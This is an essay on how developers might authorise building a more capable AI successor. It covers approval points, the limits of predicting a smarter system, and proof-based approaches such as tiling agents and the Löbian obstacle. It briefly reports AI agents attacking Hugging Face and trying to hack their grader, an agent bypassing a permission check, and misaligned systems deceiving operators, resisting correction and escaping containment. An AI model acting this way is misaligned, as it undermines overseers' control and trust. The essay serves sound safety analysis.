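# Standards for authorising the creation of a more capable AI successor

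## What it means to authorise a more capable successor

AI developers regularly replace their models with more capable ones, and they increasingly use existing models to build the new ones. Authorising a successor means deciding that this work may go ahead. The decision is difficult partly for technical reasons, because the evidence has to concern a system that nobody has built yet or that its judges cannot fully understand. The other difficulty is settling who has the authority to weigh the evidence and who can stop a company that proceeds without it.

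A successor is a new AI system meant to be more capable than its creator, which is whoever or whatever builds it. Authorisation is a decision to let a stage of building or using the successor go ahead, made by someone entitled to make it. An engineer who starts a training run because nobody objected has not obtained authorisation, and permission to train a model does not cover selling it.

"More capable" also needs careful definition, because ability does not rise evenly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, while keeping the program working. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times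 faster. Yet Anthropic also reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. A system can therefore be better than its creator at one part of research and worse at another. Skill at AI research as a whole matters most for authorisation, because a system uses that skill to build the next one.

### People, people using AI, and AI alone

For most of the field's history, groups of people created AI systems. They wrote the code, chose the experiments and read the results, and in principle someone in each group could explain why every part of the system was there.

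When staff use AI models to build the successor, the models write most of the code and run many of the experiments, while the staff set the aims and decide what to accept. The staff then learn about the new system partly from the models' own reports. An AI acting with no person involved would pick the problem, then design, train and deploy the successor.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, has a scale for how much AI is involved in a task. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL0 means no AI involvement. At AL3, the AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and at AL5, it works with no human in the loop.

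AL4 and AL5 are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. The game theorist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asks how to class a process in which the AI does everything and humans only supply more hardware or approve proposed steps. He worries that people will lose track of what is going on and keep approving because the AI argues that doing so is safe. He compares them to a judge who must decide on bail and sees only that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He reasons that if experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to resist a superhuman AI that vouches for a stronger one. This is an analogy rather than a measurement, but it yields a usable test, which is that an approval is meaningful only if the person giving it could have found grounds to refuse.

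*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "loop closure" for the extent to which a system generates tasks, obtains feedback, proposes and selects updates, and commits the changes without outside intervention. The paper also divides each round of improvement into separate operations. An updater generates candidate changes from the system's present state and experience, an evaluator guides the choice among them, and the chosen change produces the next state. The scheme covers both self-modification, in which a system changes its own code, weights or goals, and the building of a separate system. In these terms, authorisation is a hold between choosing a change and committing it. If the AI also runs the evaluator, human approval at that point may add very little.

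### From Good's argument to the figures of 2026

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good wrote, in a passage that Conitzer quotes, that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

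Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because an explosion follows only if each improvement is large enough, and comes soon enough, to produce the next, and if the physical inputs hold out. Conitzer allows that the process may fizzle out. Anthropic lists chips, energy and the limits of present methods as things that could slow it. It also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall speed. Human review of code has already become such a bottleneck at Anthropic. Good's argument also starts from a machine that beats people at everything, but a developer whose models do half the research faces the question of authorisation well before it has such a machine.

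Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones, stayed theoretical for about half a century. By 2026, new companies had formed specifically to pursue it. In September of that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

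Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, all of them self-reported. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Mint reports that by August 2026 Claude worked at AL4, the level at which AI "leads", in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, gives the starting point as 1% in March. According to both reports, Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

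A model's share of the code does not show its share of the research, because lines of code measure only quantity, as Anthropic concedes, and people still do work such as choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. To try to measure judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and gave Claude models the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Models are therefore getting better at spotting wrong turns, but they do not yet direct research better than a good researcher.

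The only substantial outside review has come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported in November that METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted much of the report, which makes METR's work harder to check.

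Less is known about the wider industry. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the available information as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary company releases. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) caution in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly scores on standard tests, may not reflect how far real work has been automated. The evidence is consistent with people using AI to do the work at Anthropic in late 2026, but it does not support the claim that AI does this work alone at any developer.

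### Five points at which someone can demand approval

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. The first stage of building one is pretraining, in which a training program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. This can take many thousands of chips weeks or months. The pretrained network has broad knowledge but is not yet a dependable assistant.

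Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader scores each attempt. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of a model's skill at long tasks comes from this stage, and so do some of its bad habits, because training also reinforces any shortcuts that the grader scores highly. Developers test the model during and after training, both for dangerous abilities and for alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues what they intend. Staff begin using it inside the company before the company releases it to customers. The stages overlap, and a developer may go back to an earlier one.

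Someone can demand approval at five points along the way.

| Approval point | What the developer can show by then | What approval permits |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Plans, forecasts from smaller training runs, the record of earlier models | Bringing the new network into existence |
| Before reinforcement learning | Tests of a network that has broad knowledge but little skill at acting | Training the model to carry out tasks, often with tools |
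| Before internal use | Tests of a nearly finished model | Access to the company's code, data and computers |
| Before the model helps build the next one | The same tests, plus experience of ordinary internal use | Work on the model's own successor |
| Before release | The fullest record of tests and use | Access for customers, including hostile ones |

Moving down the table, the evidence improves but the chance to prevent harm shrinks. Before pretraining there is no model to examine, so any standard applied then must rely on indirect evidence. A standard applied only before release can use better evidence, but it comes after much of the danger. Amodei gives an example from OpenAI, in which a swarm of the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack into the grader that scored them. This happened while OpenAI was evaluating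 the agents, and no customer had asked for the attack.

Using a model internally and using it to build its successor deserve separate approvals. Staff can let a model draft documents or look for bugs in a product without letting it touch the training of the next model. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Errors in successor training can also persist after the model that made them is gone. Gong and colleagues imagine a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, stores the trick as a reusable skill and earns a high score for it. A later model that trains on the agent's work may inherit the trick, and deleting the original agent would not remove it.

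### Evidence, judge and consequence

A workable approval rule has to specify what evidence the developer must produce, who judges it, and what happens if it is missing. Arguments about approval often conflate these three questions. Anthropic similarly says that a credible pause in development would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates.

Published proposals tend to be firmer on one question than on the others. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, endorses limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Turning that aim into an approval rule would require settling how to measure capability relative to people, whose measurement counts, and what a company must do when it reaches the limit. Amodei's September essay is more definite about who judges. It proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who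 work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and training processes. The duties he lists do not include a veto over a training run. Two months later, his outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) keeps the evaluators and adds risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a principle of pacing the frontier. Risk assessments and tests supply evidence, whereas a speed limit can hold back a developer even when its evidence is good.

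Even well-disposed experts find it hard to say what evidence to require. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should proceed. The list was long and varied. Some members wanted fewer weaknesses in computer security, some wanted a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems, and one condition was that the resulting AI should not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members were picturing different outcomes: a stronger version of today's digital systems, an AI that runs factories and robots, or one whose concepts people cannot grasp. Secure networks are a sensible condition for the first but almost irrelevant for the last. Any list of required evidence therefore depends on a forecast of what the successor will be like,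 and people who disagree about the forecast will keep disagreeing about the list.

The question of consequence gets the least attention, though it may settle the most cases. Suppose the tests of a new model come back inconclusive. With the same evidence and the same judge, the developer would go ahead under a rule that lets it proceed unless the judge finds danger, but would wait under a rule that requires the judge to find safety first. A rule could also set an intermediate consequence, such as a delay, a restricted form of use, or a duty to publish the reasons for going ahead. Inconclusive results are likely when the system under test is more capable than its examiners, so the default matters a great deal.

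### A developer with M1 plans M2

The competing standards are easier to compare using one hypothetical case. A developer has a model, M1, that does most of the developer's engineering, while staff still choose the research directions and decide which results to trust. The developer now plans to build M2, which it expects to be better at AI research than both M1 and the staff. M1's role resembles Claude's at Anthropic in 2026, but M2's expected ability goes beyond anything in Anthropic's published measurements.

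M1 would write much of the code that trains M2, and probably much of the software that tests it. The staff could not read all of this code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer already checks proposed changes before they enter the codebase, partly because people cannot keep up. A fault in M1 that the staff have missed may therefore affect both M2 and the evidence about M2. Good behaviour by M1 would not be enough to justify authorising M2 either, since M2 will be a different system with abilities that M1 lacks. Once M2 has permission to help build models, it will take over M1's role, and the staff will face the same decision about M3.

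If M1 were acting alone, no staff would be there to assemble or read evidence. Any human authorisation would have to come earlier, when people decided whether to let M1 act alone, and it would in effect cover M2 and everything M2 went on to build.

Standards differ on what the developer must produce before building M2. The strictest technical standard requires a proof that M2's design is safe. Others would accept a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Some would rely on a favourable verdict from M1 and other models of its generation, and others on an outside body's consent at each stage. Those who want a ban for now would require scientific consensus and public agreement, which no single company can produce. Under the most permissive standard, the developer needs no special permission.

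## Why a creator cannot fully predict a more capable mind

Whichever standard the developer adopts for M2, its staff will have to judge a system that is better at AI research than they are. A short argument, usually illustrated with chess, explains why they cannot predict everything M2 will do, though they can still know a good deal about it.

### If you could predict the moves, you could play them

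In the 1990s, IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play at least as well as the program by making the moves you predicted. So if you are a weaker player than Deep Blue, you cannot predict its move in every position. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, applies this argument to Deep Blue's programmers. By making the program better at chess than they were, they gave up the ability to predict its exact moves.

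The same argument applies to research. The developer wants M2 because it can do research better than the staff can. If the staff could predict which experiments M2 would choose, how it would interpret the results and what code it would write next, they could do the work without M2 and would already match it as researchers.

The idea began as a problem in fiction. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once sent the magazine editor John Campbell a story about a superhuman character, and Campbell's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, another Arbital entry, reprints Vinge's account and gives the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's rephrasing, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied the point to the real future. He wrote that writers who tried to extrapolate technology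 had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because beings more intelligent than people would make the decisions beyond it.

Soares and Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later applied the argument to an AI that builds its own successor. In their *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, they point out that a parent agent cannot check what its successor would do in every scenario. If it could, it would already know the successor's actions, and the successor would not be any smarter. They credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) with naming this the "Vingean principle". M1 acting alone would therefore face the same difficulty with M2 as the staff do.

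The argument proves only that some predictions must fail. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move with certainty when there is only one legal move. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result, but the result concerns exact and consistent forecasts of particular actions. Even so, good average accuracy would do little to reassure someone approving M2. A forecaster who predicts 39 of Deep Blue's 40 moves can still lose because of the one they missed, and errors will tend to occur where the stronger mind has found something the forecaster has not.

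A person could, in theory, predict Deep Blue's every move by doing all its calculations on paper, as one reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected, but this would take impossibly long. A developer can therefore have a system's code without knowing what the code will do. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a complicated machine in a box. You may know exactly how the machine works and still be unable to say which of two chutes a ball will come out of. For M2, the practical equivalent of the paper calculation is to run M2 and watch. The developer can do this only once M2 exists, and only for the situations the developer tries.

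The objection does matter for a successor that is merely fast. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", roughly a human mind running at high speed, from a "strong" kind that differs in more than speed. He doubted that even a thousand years of thought would give a dog's mind any human insight. If M2 were just a fast version of its staff, they could reconstruct any one of its decisions given enough time. Extra review time helps much less if M2 uses ideas that the reviewers cannot follow.

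### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what it means for a weak chess player to believe that Kasparov is better than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", when the weak player would guess the same move for both in any given position. He answers that the belief is a prediction that a game between them will end in one of the very many positions in which Kasparov has won. A win for Mr. G would count against it.

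He also gives a more everyday example, in which a friend drives you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot predict which way he will turn at any junction, but you are confident that you will arrive. For that, you need to know that he wants you to catch your flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get you there, but not which route he will take or even where the journey starts.

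Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict the particular actions of an agent smarter than oneself, while still being able to predict something about their results. It differs from plain ignorance. For example, suppose a chess game depends on ten choices, each between a sound move and a losing one, and you cannot tell which is which. You would give each move a 50% chance, whether your opponent was Deep Blue or a program that flips a coin. The coin-flipper will choose correctly all ten times in about one game in a thousand (1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024), while Deep Blue nearly always will. You would expect opposite results from them despite making the same forecast for each move, because you know that Deep Blue selects moves for their effect on the result.

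Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) argues that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the more strongly he expects to lose, because the player has probably seen something good that he missed. By contrast, an unexpected move from a program that picks at random is probably a bad move.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he was making a mystery of something ordinary, and one pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C lets you predict a room's temperature without predicting when the heating will come on. The reader is right, because the thermostat acts in whatever way brings the room back to its target. But the prediction depends on knowing that target, which somebody set and can read off the dial. Kasparov's aim came from the rules of chess, and a long record of games showed how well he pursued it. M2's aims will come from training, and it will have no record when the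 developer decides whether to build it. A developer who is confident in M2's ability but less sure of its aims can predict only that M2 will probably get whatever it pursues.

Arbital allows that people can know some things about a system even when its aims are unclear. Someone who found a well-made alien machine could guess that its superconducting cables carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. The staff might expect M2 to make good use of computing power whatever project it was pursuing. That would help them decide what to guard, but they still wouldn't know whether the project was one they wanted.

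### Reasoning about every possible action

Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, gave the name "Vingean reflection" to a creator's reasoning about a successor whose actions it cannot predict in detail. Such reasoning has to be abstract. Compare two claims that the staff might try to establish:

- When M2 observes *o*, it will take action *a*, and *a* is safe.
- For every *o* that M2 might observe, whatever action M2 takes will satisfy condition *S*.

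Only the claim about action *a* requires the staff to predict M2's choice. According to Arbital, a creator should mention its successor's observations, internal states and actions only inside quantifiers such as "for every" and "there exists".

A small mathematical model shows how someone can know that such a claim is true. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with two parts. The clever part, which they call the suggester, is not fully trusted. It looks at an observation *o* and proposes an action *a*, together with a formal proof that

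EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, *f*(*o*)).

EU is expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and *f*(*o*) is a fallback action, such as doing nothing. The other part of the agent checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action *a*, and otherwise it takes *f*(*o*). Nobody has to guess what the suggester will find, because the agent does at least as well as the fallback, measured by EU, as long as the proof system proves only true statements. The proof does not protect anything people care about that EU leaves out.

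The guarantee is hard to extend to a successor that reasons in the same way because of the Löbian obstacle, a limit on how far a consistent reasoner can trust its own proof system. MIRI's *New report* also acknowledges, in its summary of the 2015 paper, that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. This kind of claim is still useful without the proofs. If M2 runs on a computer with no network connection, the staff can say, without predicting what it will write, that nothing it writes there will reach a customer over the internet.

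A claim about every action must cover actions against the barrier itself. Vinge thought confinement impractical for this reason. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and supposed that the readers would find a way out over some years of their own time. This is only a thought experiment, and a prisoner with no useful tools may stay locked up however quickly he thinks. But Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in *An Alien Mind* that AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems. Isolation that would contain M1 may therefore fail to contain M2.

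Some conditions are also much easier to write down than others. Soares and Fallenstein think that existing methods of checking software could ensure that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. They consider an AI general running an entire war a different problem, because it would have far more freedom and could devise strategies that nobody expected. M2 would choose its own research directions, so it is closer to the general than to the drone, unlike a model that repairs faults in a known program.

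### When a weaker judge can still decide

Judging an answer often takes less skill than finding it. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes. If you look for them by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, you succeed only at the 23rd prime, 83. If somebody tells you the answer is 83 × 97, you can confirm it with one multiplication. For a number with two more digits, finding the primes this way may take nearly ten times as many divisions, but checking them takes only a slightly longer multiplication. Better factoring methods exist, but for very large numbers, finding the primes by any publicly known method for ordinary computers is still vastly harder than checking them.

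The staff could therefore use some of M2's answers even though they would never have found them. The suggester model also relies on the difference between finding and checking, since the part that checks a proof can be much simpler than the part that discovers it. This weakens any argument that we cannot safely use a system simply because we cannot predict it.

Checking an answer is not always easier than finding it. If a chess program announces checkmate, a novice can confirm it by going through the king's possible escapes. But if the program makes a quiet move and rates it the best available, confirming that rating may take as much chess skill as finding the move. Much of M2's work would be similarly hard to check. For example, if M2 proposed changing how M3 learns in order to make M3 more honest, no simple calculation like multiplication could confirm that the change would work. Experiments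 are needed to find out how well weaker overseers handle such cases.

Checking an answer also doesn't reveal what else M2 did while producing it. For example, a program could correctly factor 8,051 and also copy a password. And when the staff authorise M2, nobody has seen most of the answers it will produce. They must either check each answer at the pace M2 produces them, or know something about M2 that applies to all its answers.

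The developer could instead build something simpler. Arbital notes that the chess argument fails when a task is so simple and closed that people already know the best play. In noughts and crosses, for example, two players who make no mistakes always draw, and a superhuman mind could do no better. Vinge's opinion was that any rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous design. This is too sweeping, because a restriction has little effect on ability if it blocks only actions that the task never needs. A model that designs experiments can design them just as well if it cannot make payments. But M2's purpose is open-ended research, and a design simple enough for the staff to predict in full would not serve it.

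Because abilities improve unevenly, the chess argument applies only to the skills in which M2 exceeds its judges. People who are better than M2 at choosing research goals, for example, can still assess the goals it chooses. But even a weaker system may be unpredictable. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that is less competent than a person overall but could still surprise people with its strategies because it searches among options they find hard to think about. Pachocki adds that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure, and that as models overtake people in more respects, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable they are. The staff may therefore be unsure which of M2's decisions they are still competent to judge.

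### Models that developers grow

Deep Blue's developers could not foresee its moves, but they knew what the moves were meant to achieve because they had written the rule for choosing them. Developers of modern AI models have no such rule. In his essay of 6 September 2026, Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers set up the training, which produces the network by repeating a simple adjustment an enormous number of times. Researchers can identify small mechanisms in the network, much as neuroscientists can in a brain, but they have no complete account of how the whole works. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments and says that their results sometimes surprise OpenAI and become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

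Pachocki argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence does, so people cannot assume that it follows human principles by default or extends them to new situations as a person would. Fortune (2026) summarised his essay as likening AI to an alien lifeform, which goes further than his argument. The essay offers no measurements of how much developers understand, but Pachocki has close knowledge of OpenAI's training runs.

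This ignorance is separate from Vingean uncertainty. It applies to M1 as well as M2, and to models much weaker than the people who train them. Better science could reduce it, but even a perfect understanding of M2's mechanisms would not let the staff foresee all its moves. The two problems are worse together than either is alone, because Vingean uncertainty leaves the staff relying on knowing what M2 pursues, which is hard to find out when M2 is grown.

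Pachocki gives the example of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents kept to the boundary against manipulating people into helping them, but they crossed others and acted against the spirit of values that OpenAI had taught them in different settings. Someone who knew the training and had watched the agents keep to that one boundary could easily have concluded, wrongly, that they would keep to the rest. Pachocki says that the field has no satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, and is unlikely to develop one soon without the help of more powerful AI. If he is right, the staff may need a system like M2 to understand M2.

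If the staff cannot know M2's reasoning in advance, any standard for authorising it has to specify which of its properties they must know before they build it. Pachocki considers it crucial that future systems keep human values whether or not they believe that people are supervising them. Soares and Fallenstein want systems to remain open to correction even when they could prevent it. The staff might add limits on which computers M2 can reach, and some assurance that M3 will inherit whatever made M2 acceptable. Even stating what they want may be hard. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would struggle to give sensible instructions to an AI far more intelligent than themselves.

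## The view that a successor's safety should be proved

The staff cannot list M2's actions in advance, so they need to know something that holds whatever M2 does, which a mathematical proof can establish. Under the strictest standard, the developer may build M2 only after someone has proved that every action M2 might take satisfies a stated condition, and M2 may build M3 only with a similar proof.

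A proof is worth more than a long run of successful tests, as a simple example from arithmetic shows. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, so it passes forty tests in a row, but at *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A one-line proof can show that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number, because it equals *n* × (*n* + 1) and one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) argues that even extensive testing is not enough to justify trusting a system smarter than people. It calls for a formal understanding of why the system will behave well in situations its programmers never imagined.

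The case for requiring proof is stronger if there will be many successors. Suppose each generation has an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that later generations inherit. The chance of getting through 100 generations without one is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This assumes that nobody finds and repairs faults between generations, though engineers normally would. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that engineers always could. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so they expect a badly aligned system, by default, to have reasons to deceive its operators and resist correction. If they are wrong, a developer can tolerate some faults, and the case for requiring proof is much weaker.

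### An agent that builds only what it can vouch for

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff modelled this standard mathematically in their 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. In the paper, a property "tiles" if each generation preserves it in the next.

An agent in the model has a goal *G*, which is an exact statement about the world, and a theory *T*, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements. It takes an action *b* only if *T* proves "if I do *b*, then *G*". Building a successor is one of the actions available. Any action that provably meets the goal is acceptable, so these agents do not maximise utility, as Hibbard (2014) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*.

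Suppose that M1 is an agent of this type and wants to build M2, which will use the same theory and the same goal. M1 cannot predict M2's actions, but it knows the rule by which M2 will choose them. It would like to reason as follows:

1. M2 will do *b* only if *T* proves that *b* leads to *G*.
2. If *T* proves that *b* leads to *G*, then *b* does lead to *G*.
3. Therefore whatever M2 does will lead to *G*, and M1 may build it.

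Line 2 is harder to prove than it looks, because M1 has to prove it within *T* and for every *b*. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, explains why delegating is harder than approving a single action. M1 can approve one action by examining the proof for that action, but to delegate, it must affirm in advance that every such judgement M2 might ever make is correct.

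### Why a theory cannot vouch for itself

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, rules out this blanket assurance. It applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic, because sentences and proofs can be encoded as numbers, which lets the theory express facts about its own proofs. According to the theorem, if *T* proves the statement "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", then *T* proves *P*.

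The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *S* be the sentence "If *T* proves *S*, then *P*". Ordinary methods of logic can construct such a sentence for any *P*. Now assume that *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", and proceed in steps:

1. Imagine that *T* proves *S*. Then *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*", because that is what *S* means.
2. *T* can also check its own proof of *S*, so it proves "*T* proves *S*".
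3. From these two results *T* derives *P*. So if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves *P*. *T* can itself carry out the reasoning up to this point.
4. By assumption, *T* proves that if *T* proves *P*, then *P*. Joining this to step 3, *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*".
5. But that sentence is *S*. So *T* really does prove *S*, and nobody has to imagine it any longer.
6. *T* can check this proof too, so it proves "*T* proves *S*". With step 4, it follows that *T* proves *P*.

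The argument holds for any *P*. If *T* proves, for every sentence, that the sentence is true if *T* proves it, then *P* can be "0 = 1", and *T* is inconsistent and proves everything. Limiting this principle to claims about the goal does not help M1 either. Let *P* be "if M2 deletes the safety tests, then *G*". Once *T* contains line 2 of M1's reasoning, it proves this sentence and the same sentence about every other action. M1 would then have a formally valid but worthless proof in favour of anything M2 might do, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

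Other formal accounts of belief have the same problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents, become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

The obstacle only prevents M1 from trusting M2 in advance. If M2 gives M1 a finished proof, M1 can check it line by line and accept the conclusion. Weaver therefore considers forbidding the new agent to act and using it only as a theorem-proving assistant. That is safe in the model, but the developer wants M2 to run research that M1 could not, and M1 would have to check every step.

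### Trust that runs out

M1 can trust the proofs of a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. The theories can form a series that starts with ordinary arithmetic, *T*₀. *T*₁ adds to *T*₀, for every statement *P*, the axiom "if *T*₀ proves *P*, then *P*". *T*₂ adds the same kind of axiom about *T*₁, and so on. Each theory has these axioms about the theory below it, never about itself, so Löb's theorem causes no difficulty.

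An agent that reasons with *T*₅ can build a successor that reasons with *T*₄. That successor can build one that uses *T*₃, and after five generations the newest agent uses *T*₀. It cannot approve any successor that chooses its actions by proofs in *T*₀. Starting at level 1,000 only delays this problem until the thousandth generation. Each new agent must also be able to prove less than its creator, even though it may be faster and better informed.

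Weaver notes that the tiling paper contains two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each agent can prove that it should activate the next and none falls below a set level of deductive strength. One of these, "Marcello's waterfall" (named after Herreshoff), gives each generation a slightly different theory, arranged so that the descent from one theory to the next never ends.

The waterfall has a serious flaw. Suppose the goal is that a fault is eventually repaired. M1 proves that M2 will see to it, so M1 may leave the fault alone. M2 does the same with M3, and so on, so the repair never happens. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that explains the failure. In any endless series of theories that extend ordinary arithmetic, where each proves the next one sound, every theory has "only nonstandard models".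 None of the theories is true of the ordinary whole numbers, and they can be true only of structures with extra "numbers" larger than all of these. A proof that the repair will happen "at some step" may therefore refer to a step numbered by one of these extras, which counting up from zero never reaches.

A modified version, the consistency waterfall, avoids this by having each theory prove only that the next is free of contradictions. That is enough to ensure that a proved claim such as "M2 never sends the password" is true, as long as a mechanical check could determine what M2 does at each step. If the claim were false, M2 would send the password at some step, and the theory that proved the claim could also verify that step, which would be a contradiction. But a theory free of contradictions can still prove a false claim that something good will eventually happen.

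### One theory for every generation

Parametric polymorphism, another repair from the tiling paper, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. When a successor proves a statement about κ, its creator may rely on that statement only with κ − 1 in place of κ. Suppose that M1 must show that nothing will go wrong for κ steps, and that building M2 takes one step, which M1 can check directly. M2 will act only on a proof that nothing will go wrong for κ steps after that. M1 may count on κ − 1 of those steps, and the building step makes κ in total. M2 can later use the same argument for M3.

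The drawback is that an agent trusts an exact copy of itself on only some of its goals. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a forum post written after a MIRI workshop, illustrates this with an agent that faces a hard decision. The agent sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, prove an action safe and choose it. Copying that choice would save the agent work, but this method lets it trust copies only about future decisions, not the present one. A reader of the post thought this limit was right, because some version of the agent should check each decision instead of leaving the check to another.

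Waterfall agents, by contrast, can trust successors but not exact copies of themselves, so they want to rewrite themselves each time they examine their own code. According to the post, most agents of this family that have a strict safety requirement also prefer to destroy themselves, because they cannot prove that they will stay safe. Parametric polymorphism avoids that outcome.

The same obstacle arises when an agent relies on its own records. An agent that proves a hard theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later can conclude that it once proved the theorem. But to conclude that the theorem is true, it needs the same assurance that Löb's theorem rules out. Weaver suggested letting the agent act on "it is provable that *P*" as though it were *P*, without adding *P* to its beliefs. According to the post, this solves the notebook problem but neither the copying problem nor the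 original obstacle.

These repairs show that, in a simple enough world, a creator can approve a smarter successor without predicting its actions. But they remain almost entirely theoretical. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented parametric polymorphism in HOL, a system for writing and checking formal proofs. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that they met difficulties the earlier theory had not revealed, and HOL is far easier to reason about than an AI model.

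### Trust by degrees

These problems all come from demanding certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents who reason with probabilities, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a detailed account of how such agents might trust their own thinking. It describes a "logical inductor", a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. If these probabilities are treated as market prices, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

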